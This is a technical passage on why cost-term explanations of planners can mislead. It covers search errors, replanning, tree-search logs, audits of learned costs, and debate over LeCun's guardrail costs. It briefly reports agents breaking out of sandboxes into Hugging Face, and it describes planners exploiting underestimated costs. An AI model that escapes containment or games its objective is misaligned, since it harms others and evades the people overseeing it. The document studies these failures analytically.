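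DINO-WM and DDP-WM read actions in blocks of five. In their training data for Push-T, neighbouring actions are similar, and 79% of the variation is in the block averages. The released planner samples all five actions independently, so they tend to cancel out. If each action has a standard deviation of 1, the block average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, compared with 0.89 in the training data. Only 4.7% of the planner's initial block averages are at least 0.89 from zero, so it seldom tries sustained movements like those in the training data.

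The researchers changed the planner so that it samples one action for each block and repeats it five times. The proportion of initial block averages at least 0.89 from zero rises to 37%, and a Push-T plan has 10 numbers to choose instead of 50. The model, the cost and the number of plans scored stayed the same. These were the failures on the three tasks:

| Model | Episodes | Released planner | Changed sampling | Search error, at least |
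|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 450 | 28 | 10 | 64% |
| DDP-WM | 450 | 36 | 18 | 50% |
| JEPA-WMs | 288 | 71 | 33 | 54% |
| All three | 1,188 | 135 | 61 | 55% |

Failures fell by 74, so at least 55% of the reported failures were caused by the search. Allowing for chance variation between episodes, the lower limit is 38% at 95% confidence. The share is at least 74% for the two navigation tasks, but only 34% for Push-T. Some of the remaining failures may also have been caused by the search, because a better one might avoid them.

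The new planner succeeded in 98 episodes where the released one failed, but failed in 24 where the released one succeeded. The bound describes failure rates over many episodes, so an engineer who wants to explain a single failure still has to try other searches on that episode.

On the Wall task, the search mattered more than the choice between DINO-WM and DDP-WM. DINO-WM failed 13 times with the released planner. Replacing its prediction network with DDP-WM's removed 2 of these failures, while changing the planner's sampling removed 11.

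Further tests on DDP-WM separated the starting spread from the other changes. This table gives the number of failures in 450 episodes:

| Sampling | Initial spread of block averages 0.45 | Initial spread of block averages 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent actions | 36 | 14 |
| One repeated action | 44 | 18 |

Repeating actions without widening the spread gave no improvement. Widening alone was enough for DDP-WM, but the same change to the released planner increased JEPA-WMs' failures from 71 to 99. A starting distribution that works well for one model may therefore not work for another.

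The number of planning rounds also affected the results. The planner could plan and act for up to three rounds. In 600 navigation episodes with DINO-WM and DDP-WM, the released planner left 179 unsolved after the first round and 33 after the third. With the changed sampling, 110 remained unsolved after the first round and 6 after the third.

The study's objective has only one term, so the study measures the search's share of failures but doesn't test attribution between terms, and the connection with attribution is an inference. Both planners used the same objective, so no breakdown of it could explain why one failed more often than the other. If a planner with several named terms uses a search with similar weaknesses, a term-by-term explanation will also leave out the search's influence. The 55% figure doesn't show how large that influence would be.

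Failed tasks are also only indirect evidence that a search misses lower-cost plans. On 24 Push-T tasks with JEPA-WMs, the median predicted cost of the returned plans was 0.089 with the released sampling and 0.075 with the changed sampling. This suggests that the released planner often missed lower-cost plans on those tasks.

### When a request for an alternative returns a better plan

Replanning with a user's suggestion as a constraint can also expose a missed plan. Let $X$ be the set of plans permitted in the original problem, and $X'$ the set of those that also follow the suggestion. Since every plan in $X'$ is also in $X$,

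$$\min_{q \in X'} J(q) \ge \min_{q \in X} J(q)$$

An exact planner can therefore never find an alternative with a lower total than its original plan. If the user asks why the robot didn't take S and the program returns a route with a total of 11, the original search must have missed that route.

This happened often when Krarup and colleagues tested their question-answering method on 840 randomly generated questions. They used the planner POPF on 12 problems about scheduling a space station's crew, stacking crates and operating lifts. The planner had three minutes for each problem (six for one of the crate problems), with or without the extra constraint, and they measured a plan's quality by its total duration.

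No constrained plan was better than the original on the easiest problems, but many were on the hardest. In the most extreme case, making the planner replace one action shortened a crate-stacking plan by 33%, from 256.2 to 171.3 time units. The questions were random, so they did not target any visible weakness in the plans. Krarup and colleagues conclude that the original plans were not optimal and that the constraints helped by narrowing the search.

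An alternative that is much worse than the original plan is harder to interpret. The user's suggestion itself may be the cause, or the planner may have missed a better way to follow it. For one question about crew scheduling, the original plan took 2,880 time units and the alternative took 2,541 more. For 86 of the 840 questions, the planner found no plan in the time available, which doesn't prove that none existed.

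*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* gives a simple example of both problems. A car has to travel at least 30 units and stop within 50 time units. It can set its acceleration to −1, 0 or 1. The planner's first plan takes 32 time units because the car accelerates for only 1 unit and then coasts slowly most of the way. This plan is acceptable because the goal sets only an upper limit on the time, but it is far from the fastest.

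When the user asks why the car didn't stop accelerating later, the planner returns a plan that takes 18 time units. Repeated requests for a shorter plan eventually bring the duration down to 10.95, and then the planner finds nothing shorter. No shorter plan exists. By basic mechanics, the fastest method is to accelerate fully for the first half of the distance and brake fully for the second half, which takes $2\sqrt{30}$, or about 10.95, time units. The original plan took almost three times as long as necessary.

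The user can also ask why the car didn't stop accelerating earlier. The planner then returns a plan that takes 41.5 time units, and the thesis uses this increase to explain the original timing. But pausing acceleration early doesn't make the trip slow, because the car can accelerate again. It could accelerate for 0.5 time units, coast for 0.25, resume full acceleration and then brake, finishing in about 11.2 units. The explanation is wrong because the planner missed much better plans for both the original problem and the alternative.

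Using the same planner for both problems has an advantage because users of safety-critical systems want explanations from a planner and a model they already trust, according to *Towards Explainable AI Planning as a Service* (Cashmore, Collins and colleagues, 2019). The paper's program checks each alternative against the original model and reports the difference in cost, and the paper recognises that the alternative may be the better plan. However, a planner that misses S once may miss it again, so this method can reveal a search error but cannot rule one out.

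The answer also depends on how the program translates the user's question into a constraint. In an example from Cashmore and colleagues, the user asks why a warehouse robot didn't pick up a nearby pallet. The planner returns a plan in which the robot picks up the pallet and immediately puts it down again, which adds 3.5 time units to an optimal plan. When the user asks for the robot to deliver the pallet as well, the new plan adds only 1.5, so the first answer greatly overstated the extra time needed for what the user had in mind.

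### Explanations from search records

Replanning shows what a new search finds, but not what the original search examined. A record of the original search can supply this information. Recent work on such records concerns Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible action sequences by repeating these steps:

1. Start from the current situation and follow actions that look promising or that the search has rarely tried.
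2. Add a new action to the tree.
3. Simulate what might happen next, often by choosing random actions.
4. Use the result to update the average value and the number of visits for each action along the path.

The search can stop at any time and return an action, such as the one with the most visits. It will find the best action if it runs forever, but a limited search may barely explore some branches.

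In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) generate explanations from these records for a program that can play more than 1,400 games. In one position in ultimate tic-tac-toe, the program chose a move with an estimated 54.04% chance of winning, although another move's estimate was 0.02 percentage points higher. The explanation correctly attributes the choice to the number of times the search had visited that move.

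The difference was much larger in a position from Gomoku, a game in which players try to place five pieces in a row. The chosen move had an estimated 54.91% chance of winning, but 95 other moves had higher estimates, including one of 100%. According to the explanation, the program chose its move because of an additional score, which also counts simulations where a player makes the same move later. The search had run 4,671 simulations for 221 possible moves, including 1,111 for the chosen move. That left an average of about 16 for each of the others, too few for a precise estimate.

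Some versions of tree search also record the best and worst results still possible from each position. In a position from the game Breakthrough, the chosen move averaged only 0.46 on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). But the search had proved that the move would lead to a win within two turns, so exploring other branches couldn't reveal a better result. Kowalski and colleagues suggest using the number of solved branches to indicate how certain an explanation is.

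The record may not contain enough information to answer a question. In the method from *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues, 2026), a language model identifies the part of the saved tree that the question concerns, and a rule-based check with human involvement determines whether it contains enough evidence. If not, the planner runs more simulations from that point. The language model then writes an answer using the values, visit counts and risks in the tree.

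The researchers tested the method on 21 questions about an agent crossing a slippery grid with holes in it. The check gave the right result for all 21, but the language model correctly identified the action being asked about in only 15. The researchers didn't evaluate the additional simulations separately.

These simulations can show whether a neglected action was better than the chosen one. If it was, the original search made an error. If it was worse, the new evidence supports the choice but can't explain why the planner made it, because that evidence didn't exist at the time.

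Even a complete record doesn't guarantee a correct explanation. In one example from Lu and colleagues, the agent moved left because that action had the highest average value, −0.733. The language model's answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1% in one place and 78.4% in another. The risk of moving left was 58.4%, so moving down would be safer if the lower figure were correct. The answer also compares moving left with only two alternatives and doesn't explain why it omits the rest, as the researchers acknowledge.

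Neither system divides an action's value among the terms of an objective. A planner could store each term's value separately for every simulation, and the averages for the terms would add up to the average total. These averages would still be unreliable for actions with few visits.

### Checking the search

Several checks can help engineers decide whether a search is reliable enough for the explanation that they want to give:

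| Check | Kind of attribution it protects |
|---|---|
| Lower bound on the best possible cost | Claims that the chosen plan beats every alternative |
| Repeated runs with different random seeds | Leave-one-out tests, weight thresholds and Shapley shares |
| Stronger search on the same objective | Claims that the objective, not the search, led to the choice |
| Log of the candidates examined | Claims that the planner rejected a particular alternative because of its costs |

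None of these is needed to say that P costs 8 units less than Q, which requires only the correct costs of the two routes.

**Lower bounds.** If no permitted plan can have an objective value below $L$, then the chosen plan $p$ is at most $J(p) - L$ worse than the best one. For the routes, adding the lowest value of each term gives a simple bound of $L = 5$, so P is at most 7 units worse than the best route. This bound is valid only if the lowest values are taken over every permitted route, including those the search missed.

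A tighter bound of 10.5 would show that P is at most 1.5 units worse than the best route. Only a bound equal to P's total would prove that P is optimal. Routes with similar totals can still differ more in individual terms. S's total is only 1 unit lower than P's, but S takes 3 fewer units of time. Engineers also need a new bound after changing the objective for a leave-one-out test.

A search's failure to find a plan below a certain cost doesn't establish a lower bound on cost. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* notes that no algorithm can settle every planning problem of the kind it studies. It therefore proposes a separate method, bounded reachability analysis, for proving that a particular problem has no solution. An engineer could use this method to establish a lower bound by adding a limit on the plan's cost and proving that no plan satisfies it.

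Before deleting a term, an engineer should run the planner several times with the full objective and different random seeds. If the plan varies between runs, getting a different plan from one run without the term is not evidence that the term matters. The engineer can compare the best plan from several runs with the term to the best plan from several runs without it. If each run has a 30% chance of finding S, ten runs have a 97% chance of finding it at least once.

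Shapley shares need the most care because they require a planning result for every combination of terms. If the search misses a better plan for one combination, the shares of several terms can change.

Agreement between runs doesn't prove that the plan is optimal. If the starting distribution makes the better plan S almost impossible to sample, the planner will keep returning P whatever the seed.

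A leave-one-out test also allows a check that needs no further planning. Let $p$ be the original plan, $q$ the plan after deleting term $i$, and $J_{-i}$ the objective without that term. If both searches found the best plan, then

$$J(p) \le J(q) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{-i}(q) \le J_{-i}(p)$$

If the first condition fails, the original search missed $q$. For example, suppose the robot switches from P to S after the engineer deletes the collision term. The full objective is 11 for S and 12 for P, so the original search missed the better plan, S, and the test is invalid. If the second condition fails, the new search missed $p$.

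Together, the conditions imply that $w_i c_i(q) \ge w_i c_i(p)$, so deleting a cost can't make an exact planner switch to a plan with less of that cost. If deleting the time term led the robot to a faster route, at least one of the searches must have missed a better plan.

Engineers can strengthen the search by increasing its budget, widening the starting distribution or using a different search method, while keeping the model, objective and constraints the same. They should then compare the plans' totals under the objective. A higher success rate at the task isn't enough, because a plan with a better total may do worse at the task if the objective is wrong.

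Whether to explain the plan with the stronger search depends on the question. Engineers need the strongest search available to find out which plan the objective favours. But to predict what the robot will do after the objective's weights change, they have to test the robot's own planner, including its weaknesses, as CLEMO does.

A useful log contains every plan the search scored, with a separate cost for each term of the objective. When a user asks about a route, the program can then tell whether the search examined and rejected it or never considered it. For a planner that samples 9,000 plans per round, with three costs each, the log needs only 27,000 cost values per round, plus the plans themselves.

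A sampling search may never score the exact route the user has in mind, so the program has to look for similar candidates and calculate the cost of the user's route separately. For a tree search, the log should also include the abandoned branches and the number of simulations behind each estimate. The search might have abandoned S because of a high early cost, before reaching its lower-cost later stages, and the final costs of P and S alone would not show this.

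## Claims that planners with separate cost terms are interpretable

Engineers often call a planner interpretable because its objective has separate terms. The word can stand for four different claims:

- People can understand what each term measures.
- The terms explain why the planner chose a particular plan.
- Changing a term or its weight changes the plan in a predictable way.
- The terms make the system safe.

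Anyone can understand the delivery robot's time, collision and intrusion costs. But they can't tell from the meaning of these terms alone that changing the weight on intrusion has no effect on the choice among P, Q and R, or that tripling the weight on time sends the robot through private offices. The claim that people understand the terms and the claim that they can predict how the weights affect the plan therefore need separate evidence.

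### Named costs and cost maps in driving

Sadat, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Jointly Learnable Behavior and Trajectory Planning for Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe a planner with an "interpretable cost function". Its objective is a weighted sum, like the delivery robot's. Engineers wrote a formula for each cost, and a learning algorithm sets the weights from driving data. These are some of the costs:

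| Cost | What raises it |
|---|---|
| Overlap | Occupying the predicted position of another road user |
| Obstacle | Coming closer than a safety distance, especially at speed |
| Headway | Following too closely to brake comfortably if the vehicle ahead stops hard |
| Yield | Passing the stopping point for a pedestrian or a crossing vehicle |
| Route | Needing more lane changes to get back to the route |
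| Dynamics | Abrupt or uncomfortable movement |

People can understand most of these terms from their definitions. The yield cost, for example, penalises passing a stopping point, because a cost based only on distance would let the car steer round a pedestrian who is about to cross. Other terms are broader than their names suggest. The dynamics cost combines eleven quantities, including sideways acceleration, curvature and jerk (how abruptly the acceleration changes), so "dynamics" in an explanation could mean a sharp turn or hard braking.

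The planner first picks a manoeuvre and a rough trajectory from a set of samples, then refines the trajectory by continuous optimisation. Both stages minimise the same objective. Sadat and colleagues point out that driving planners typically use a different objective for each stage. When the objectives differ, the costs that explain the choice of manoeuvre may not explain the trajectory the car finally follows.

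Even with a shared objective, it is less clear that the terms explain individual choices. A pedestrian in the road can raise the overlap, obstacle and yield costs together, and deleting one of several redundant terms may leave the plan unchanged. The overlap cost also depends on forecasts of where other road users will go, so a wrong forecast makes the cost wrong even though the term is named correctly. The experiments compare the planner's trajectories with human driving and measure their safety, but they don't test how well the costs explain the car's driving.

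Zeng, Luo and colleagues, in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, use the same word for a very different objective. Their neural network takes laser scans and a map, and produces a grid of costs for each future moment. The planner samples trajectories that the car could physically follow and adds up the costs along each one:

$$s^* = \arg\min_s \sum_t c_t(s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the car's position at time $t$, and $c_t$ is the cost grid for that time. The total cost can be split exactly by time and place, but not by reason. An engineer can see that a trajectory's cost rises near the kerb two seconds ahead, but not whether the rise comes from a pedestrian, a traffic rule or a quirk of the training data. For the delivery robot, a grid like this might show that most of route Q's cost comes from one office, but not how much of that cost is for collision and how much is for intrusion.

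The training data contain no correct values for the cost grid. Training only pushes the cost of the human driver's trajectory below the costs of other trajectories, and many different grids could achieve this. The network also marks nearby vehicles and forecasts their movements, which people can check against the scene, but a separate branch produces these outputs. The cost branch shares the same features but doesn't take the marked vehicles as an input, so the network can mark a vehicle correctly without that vehicle affecting the cost.

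To make the car keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, an engineer can raise the headway weight in Sadat and colleagues' planner and run it again. Zeng and colleagues' planner has no headway weight, so the engineer would have to retrain the network or add another cost to its output.

### A cost-based driving planner from 2026

Abouelazm, Polley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waypoint Regression*, still describe their planner as having an "interpretable cost interface". Like the planner of Zeng and colleagues, it learns a cost without dividing it into named reasons. The main change is that it gives costs only to trajectories that the car can follow, instead of to every square of a grid. It works as follows:

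1. Sample 512 trajectories in 16 groups, each representing a broad intention.
2. Predict six ways in which the traffic might develop, with a probability for each.
3. Give every trajectory a cost between 0 and 100 at each moment under each of the six predictions.
4. Combine the six costs, using the highest one for the first second and their probability-weighted average after that.
5. Blend the trajectories within each group, giving cheaper ones more influence, and choose the group with the lowest cost.

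The blended trajectory's cost is a weighted average of the costs of the trajectories in the blend, and the planner doesn't recalculate it. The cost shown for the final plan may therefore differ from the cost the network would give it.

Abouelazm and colleagues tested whether the learned costs separate safe trajectories from those that collide or leave the road. They measured this with the AUC, the chance that a random unsafe trajectory has a higher cost than a random safe one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.86 on nuScenes, the dataset they used for training and testing, but only 0.63 on driving logs from Germany that the planner had not been trained on.

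Better separation didn't always produce safer plans, since a planner can rank candidates well in general and still choose a bad one. Training the costs using only collisions and road departures raised the AUC on the German logs to 0.66, but the collision rate was 1.48%. Including distance from the human driver's trajectory in the training gave an AUC of 0.63 and a collision rate of 0.68%.

The planner also lets engineers override the learned costs without retraining. If an outside source, such as a traffic light's radio signal, gives a trajectory a penalty $E$ between 0 and 1, its cost $C$ becomes

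$$C_{\text{repaired}} = (1-E)\,C + 100E$$

The penalty raises a trajectory's cost from 20 to 60 if $E$ is 0.5, and to 100 if $E$ is 1. In one example, the planner obeyed a red light with this kind of penalty, while a rival planner had no candidates that stopped in time. This is a clear case of predictable steering, although the penalty comes from a rule outside the learned cost. The penalty is not a hard constraint, because the planner would still return a candidate if every candidate had a cost of 100.

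Reweighting tests by Hu and colleagues showed that a driving planner can be far more sensitive to some cost weights than to others. Engineers can measure how changing a weight affects the plan, but they can't predict the effect from the names of the terms alone.

### LeCun's case for objective-driven AI

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and founder of AMI Labs, argues that AI systems should choose actions by minimising explicit costs. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he calls for systems that are "controllable and safe by design", and contrasts this with fine-tuning language models. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* summarises his proposal as objective-driven systems with built-in guardrails.

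LeCun set out the architecture in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. The system uses a world model to look for the sequence of actions whose predicted states have the lowest cost. The cost of a state $s$ has two parts:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\, I_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\, T_j(s)$$

The $I_i$ are intrinsic costs, which the designers hard-wire and training can't change. The $T_j$ belong to a trainable critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic costs. For example, if the delivery robot plans only as far as the next corner, the critic has to estimate the risk of a collision beyond it. Another module, the configurator, adjusts the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the task. In later talks, LeCun distinguishes a task cost, which measures progress towards the current goal, from guardrail costs, which discourage harmful ways of reaching it.

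At a lecture reported by Brown University (2026), LeCun said that acting without being able to predict the consequences "might be dangerous". But a guardrail that is one cost in a sum can be outweighed by the other costs, as the intrusion cost is when the weight on time triples. A hard constraint can't be outweighed, but it works only if the system correctly predicts when a plan would violate it. An explanation of a choice also has to use the weights that the configurator had set when the choice was made.

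In 2023, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objected that specifying the intrinsic cost is an unsolved technical problem. The architecture has a place for this cost, but someone still has to write one that produces the intended behaviour in situations the designers never considered. For the delivery robot, a penalty for each private office is easy to write, but it also applies when someone in the office has asked for the package. A broader aim, such as avoiding harm to people, is much harder to express as a formula.

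A more favourable reading is that a separate cost module at least gives engineers a specific part to inspect. They can feed it descriptions of possible situations and check the costs without running the rest of the system. They can also change a guardrail without retraining the world model. This supports the claims that people can understand the terms and change them deliberately. Byrnes's objection still applies, because engineers can inspect a cost and miss what it leaves out. The advantage is also smaller for the critic, because its costs come from training.

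LeCun publicly treats worries about safety as engineering problems. Digital Watch reports that he compares the risk to that of air travel. In an interview for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he discussed an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the barriers meant to isolate the agents. He also said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do." If he is right, the incident shows why Byrnes's objection matters, because the agents' instructions didn't rule out the harmful way of following them.

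He took a similar position in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型，失控风险可通过工程技术控制* (2026), he said that recent security incidents had mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards, and that better system architecture and safety engineering could control the risks. 박 (2026) reports in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* that he said developing AI is safer than building jets, given suitable safety standards. In these replies, he expresses confidence that engineers can find adequate guardrails, but he doesn't specify the intrinsic costs.

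### When a learned model calculates the cost

A named cost can also be wrong because a learned model calculates it. Suppose the delivery robot uses a model to predict collision and intrusion from camera images, and the model underestimates both on route Q:

| | Time | Collision | Intrusion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | 1 | 1 | 12 |
| Q, predicted | 4 | 3 | 4 | 11 |
| Q, actual | 4 | 8 | 8 | 20 |

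The robot takes Q, and the explanation is that saving 6 units of time outweighs 2 more units of collision cost and 3 more of intrusion. These differences add up to Q's margin of 1 unit and correctly describe the calculation that led to the choice. But collision and intrusion costs in the building actually rise by 14 units, not 5, so the explanation is wrong about the plan's real effects.

Many recent world models, like those in the previous section, have a single cost, the distance between the encodings (lists of numbers) of the predicted scene and the goal. *CARE-WM* (2026) distinguishes two ways this cost can fail. The model may predict the wrong outcome, or the encoder may give a bad outcome a low cost even when the prediction is correct.

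*CARE-WM* compares three numbers for each plan: the predicted cost $\hat{C}$, the cost $C$ of the encoded outcome after running the plan, and the physical cost $J$, such as the object's actual distance from its target. Agreement between the rankings by $\hat{C}$ and $C$ measures how good the predictions are, and agreement between $C$ and $J$ measures how good the encoder is.

Small prediction errors don't necessarily change the choice. Two plans keep their order if their true costs differ by more than the sum of the largest possible errors in their predicted totals. P and R differ by 3 units, so errors of up to 1 unit in each total can't reverse them, but errors of up to 2 units can. Errors too small to change the choice can still make the explanation wrong. P's collision cost is only 1 unit higher than R's, so an error of slightly more than half a unit in each could make P's collision risk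 look lower than R's.

*World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a cost can be accurately defined and still measure mostly the wrong thing. In its task, an agent has to reach a goal in another room through a doorway. A linear formula can recover the agent's position from the encoding with an $R^2$ of 0.998 (1 would be perfect), but planning by distance to the encoded goal succeeded only 1.7% of the time.

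The researchers split the squared distance into a part related to position and a remainder. With $\delta$ for the difference between the two encodings and $P_W$ for the projection onto the directions that carry position,

$$\lVert \delta \rVert^2 = \lVert P_W\delta \rVert^2 + \lVert (I-P_W)\delta \rVert^2$$

Position made up only 0.5 to 0.7% of the total "distance to the goal". The agent's success rate rose to 90.8% when it planned with position alone, and was 1.7% when it planned with the rest alone. This experiment, which uses the same logic as deleting a term and planning again, shows that the rest of the distance outweighed the information the agent needed.

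Looking close to the goal also doesn't guarantee being able to reach it. In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) studied a ball that has to go through a doorway. A ball just across the wall from the goal looks close to it, although the route is long. They calculated the costs from actual images of the ball at each position, so the world model's predictions could not have caused the misleading values.

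They then adjusted the cost by training it on the order of images in successful trips, where later images should usually be closer to the goal, and left the encoder and world model unchanged. Success on 50 test cases rose from 54% to 98%. In the 23 cases where the wall blocked the direct path, successes rose from 4 to 22. On layouts not used in this training, the proportion of positions that the cost ranked in the same order as the shortest path rose from 71.9% to 85.8%.

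A learned cost can also stop distinguishing between plans. In *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026) removed a part of training that keeps the encodings spread out. The highest cost in a set of random plans had been 3 to 30 times the lowest, but it fell to about 1.005 times the lowest. Success at pushing a block into position fell from 49.3% to 2.0%. The cost kept its name and formula, but it was now nearly the same for every plan, so it couldn't explain why the planner chose one over another.

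### Search that exploits errors in the cost

A planner looks for plans with low predicted costs, so it tends to find plans whose costs the model underestimates. Suppose the model badly underestimates the cost of one plan in a thousand. A search that scores 9,000 random plans will include about nine such plans, and may then concentrate on the ones with the lowest predicted costs. This problem can get worse as the search gets stronger, unlike an ordinary search error.

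Pham and Bera (2026), in *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models*, give an example from Push-T, a block-pushing task. They searched for plans with the cross-entropy method, using the world model LeWorldModel (LeWM). The expert's plan had a predicted cost of 4.75. The search brought the cost down to 4.40, but the plan moved further from the expert's actions, and its largest action became 2.32 times as large as the expert's.

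A term-by-term comparison would correctly show that the new plan was better than the expert's by 0.35 under the objective, but not whether it was actually better. The example is consistent with the search exploiting errors, but doesn't prove it. Pham and Bera present it as one representative case, and a plan can differ from the expert's and still work.

Their planner, LEAP, adds a second cost:

$$E_{\text{total}} = C_{\text{latent}} + 10\,E_{\text{terminal}}$$

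The first term is the squared distance between the final predicted encoding and the encoded goal. For the second, a separate network converts the last two predicted encodings into measurements, such as an object's position, which are compared with the goal's. A plan therefore gets a high total if its predicted measurements are far from the goal's, even when its final predicted encoding is close to the encoded goal.

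Neither term can be negative, so a low total means both predicted disagreements are small. But both terms use the same predicted future, so if that prediction is wrong, both terms can be wrong even when they agree.

LEAP also changes the search. It starts from actions proposed by a network that learned from expert examples, improves them by following the gradient of the cost, and finally clips them to the permitted range. Over 100 trials on each of four tasks, average success rose from 77.5% with the old planner to 94.8% with LEAP. This comparison doesn't show how much the second term contributed. A smaller set of tests, with 50 trials per task, gives a better indication:

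| Planner and objective | Push-T | Cube | Reacher | TwoRooms | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old planner, first term | 92% | 62% | 72% | 82% | 77.0% |
| LEAP's planner, first term | 90% | 94% | 86% | 94% | 91.0% |
| LEAP's planner, second term | 34% | 56% | 22% | 96% | 52.0% |
| LEAP's planner, both terms | 94% | 100% | 92% | 100% | 96.5% |

Changing the planner raised the mean by 14 points, and adding the second term raised it by another 5.5. The researchers didn't test the old planner with both terms, so these figures show how much each change contributed only when the planner was changed first. They also don't separate the effect of the new starting point from that of the new optimiser.

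The 5.5-point gain is 11 more successes in 200 trials. Pham and Bera chose the second term's weight and the optimiser's settings using these same tests, so the gain may be smaller on new trials.

The second term didn't steer the planner smoothly, either. These are the success rates for different weights:

| Weight on second term | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 86% | 86% | 84% | 68% | 68% | 92% |
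| Mean of four tasks | 91.0% | 93.5% | 93.0% | 88.5% | 89.0% | 96.5% |

Someone who tried weights only up to 3 might conclude that increasing the term's weight was harmful. Pham and Bera suggest that at intermediate weights, the two terms lead the search towards different local solutions. Even with an exact search, a lower predicted cost would not guarantee success at the task.

A third term, which penalises movement near the end of the plan, raised the mean from 91.0% to 94.5% without the second term. Adding it to the other two lowered the mean from 96.5% to 94.0%. The interaction between the second and third terms, calculated with the formula given earlier, is

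$$94.0 - 94.5 - 96.5 + 91.0 = -6.0$$

The third term therefore helped or hurt depending on whether the second was present. The optimiser mattered about as much. Doubling its iterations from 10 to 20 with the same two-term objective lowered the mean from 96.5% to 91.0%. We'd expect this drop if further optimisation exploited errors in the cost terms, though Pham and Bera didn't test that explanation.

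### Comparing predicted costs with real outcomes

Several groups audited learned costs in 2026 by checking whether low predicted costs correspond to good results. They usually follow these steps:

1. Choose a starting state and a goal, and collect a set of candidate plans.
2. Calculate each plan's predicted cost.
3. Run every plan in a simulator from the same starting state.
4. Compare the ranking by predicted cost with the ranking by actual outcome.

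The usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

Wang and colleagues measured it at different stages of the search on Push-T. They compared LeWM with a version that had also learned to predict actions during training:

| Model | Random plans | Plans halfway through | Final best plans |
|---|---|---|---|
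| LeWM | 0.403 | 0.227 | 0.036 |
| LeWM with action training | 0.536 | 0.253 | −0.011 |

The learned cost could tell good plans from bad ones at the start but could not rank the best plans at the end. This is partly because the final plans are so similar that small errors can change their order. A learned cost may therefore correctly explain why the planner rejected a very different plan, but it is much less trustworthy as an explanation of why the chosen plan is better than another final plan.

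The same study shows that a planner doesn't necessarily make good use of information that can be read from its model. Simple formulas recovered the state and actions from both models' encodings with almost the same accuracy. But after equally short training, the planner succeeded 49.3% of the time with the original model and 92.7% with the other.

Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, ran the final candidates from the planners' own searches. These are the results for a maze task with JEPA-WM, another world model that LeCun helped develop:

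| Result in 144 episodes | Small search (320 plans) | Full search (9,000 plans) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one final candidate succeeds | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| Candidate with the lowest cost succeeds | 56.2% | 75.7% |
| Random final candidate succeeds | 34.0% | 76.9% |
| Planner succeeds when it can replan | 89.6% | 91.0% |

After the small search, picking the candidate with the lowest cost did much better than picking one at random, but it often missed a candidate that would have worked. After the full search, it did no better than random. The cost had still guided the search towards good candidates, but it couldn't justify the final choice among them.

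The planner still had a high success rate despite this weakness because it could observe the result of its first actions and plan again. Explanations of a planner's individual choices may therefore be unreliable even if it reaches its goal nine times out of ten.

To find the source of the errors, Zhang and Li also calculated the cost from the actual outcome instead of the predicted one. They measured how much worse the selected candidate was than the best available, on a scale where 0 is always picking the best and 1 is no better than picking at random. In the maze, the score fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so most of the error came from prediction. On Push-T, it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. Better predictions would have helped little there, because the distance itself was a poor measure of success.

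Li and colleagues compared several costs on the same candidates in their two-room task, using one trained model. The rank correlation with the actual route to the goal was 0.018 for the original distance, 0.860 for a distance based on the decoded position, and 0.729 for a new cost trained on recorded trips to predict the number of steps between two states. In a larger evaluation, the new cost raised success from 7.0% to 96.7% with the same world model and search method.

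Improving the ranking doesn't always help this much. On the harder versions of Push-T, Li and colleagues found that learned costs ranked candidates far better, but success rose only from 40.0% to 52.7% and from 16.0% to 22.0%. Zhang and Li trained two new costs that ranked fixed sets of candidates better, but neither raised the success rate.

*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. In 30 scenes, the rank correlation on the easy version of a task was 0.84 for a modified model and −0.02 for the plain one. Another variant ranked the candidates even better than the modified model, but its success rate was 7.8 points lower. On the medium version, the correlations were only 0.12 and −0.02. The test plans typically moved the object by less than 3 pixels, so their outcomes hardly differed.

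An average correlation can also fail to reflect the error that matters most. *Action from Adjacent Set in Physical Space Outperforms the Best Prediction* (2026) defines a "ranking blocker" as an infeasible plan with a lower predicted cost than every feasible one. If one of 300 plans is a blocker and the other 299 are in perfect order, the correlation will be close to 1, but a planner that takes the plan with the lowest predicted cost will still choose an infeasible one.

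These audits mostly concern costs for reaching a goal, so they don't show how reliable a learned guardrail would be. A guardrail needs a similar test on the plans the search ranks best, because the system is likely to carry those out. For the delivery robot, engineers could run the top-ranked plans in a simulator and compare the predicted collision cost with the collisions that occur. Testing only random routes could miss the rare ones that have a low predicted collision cost but lead to collisions.
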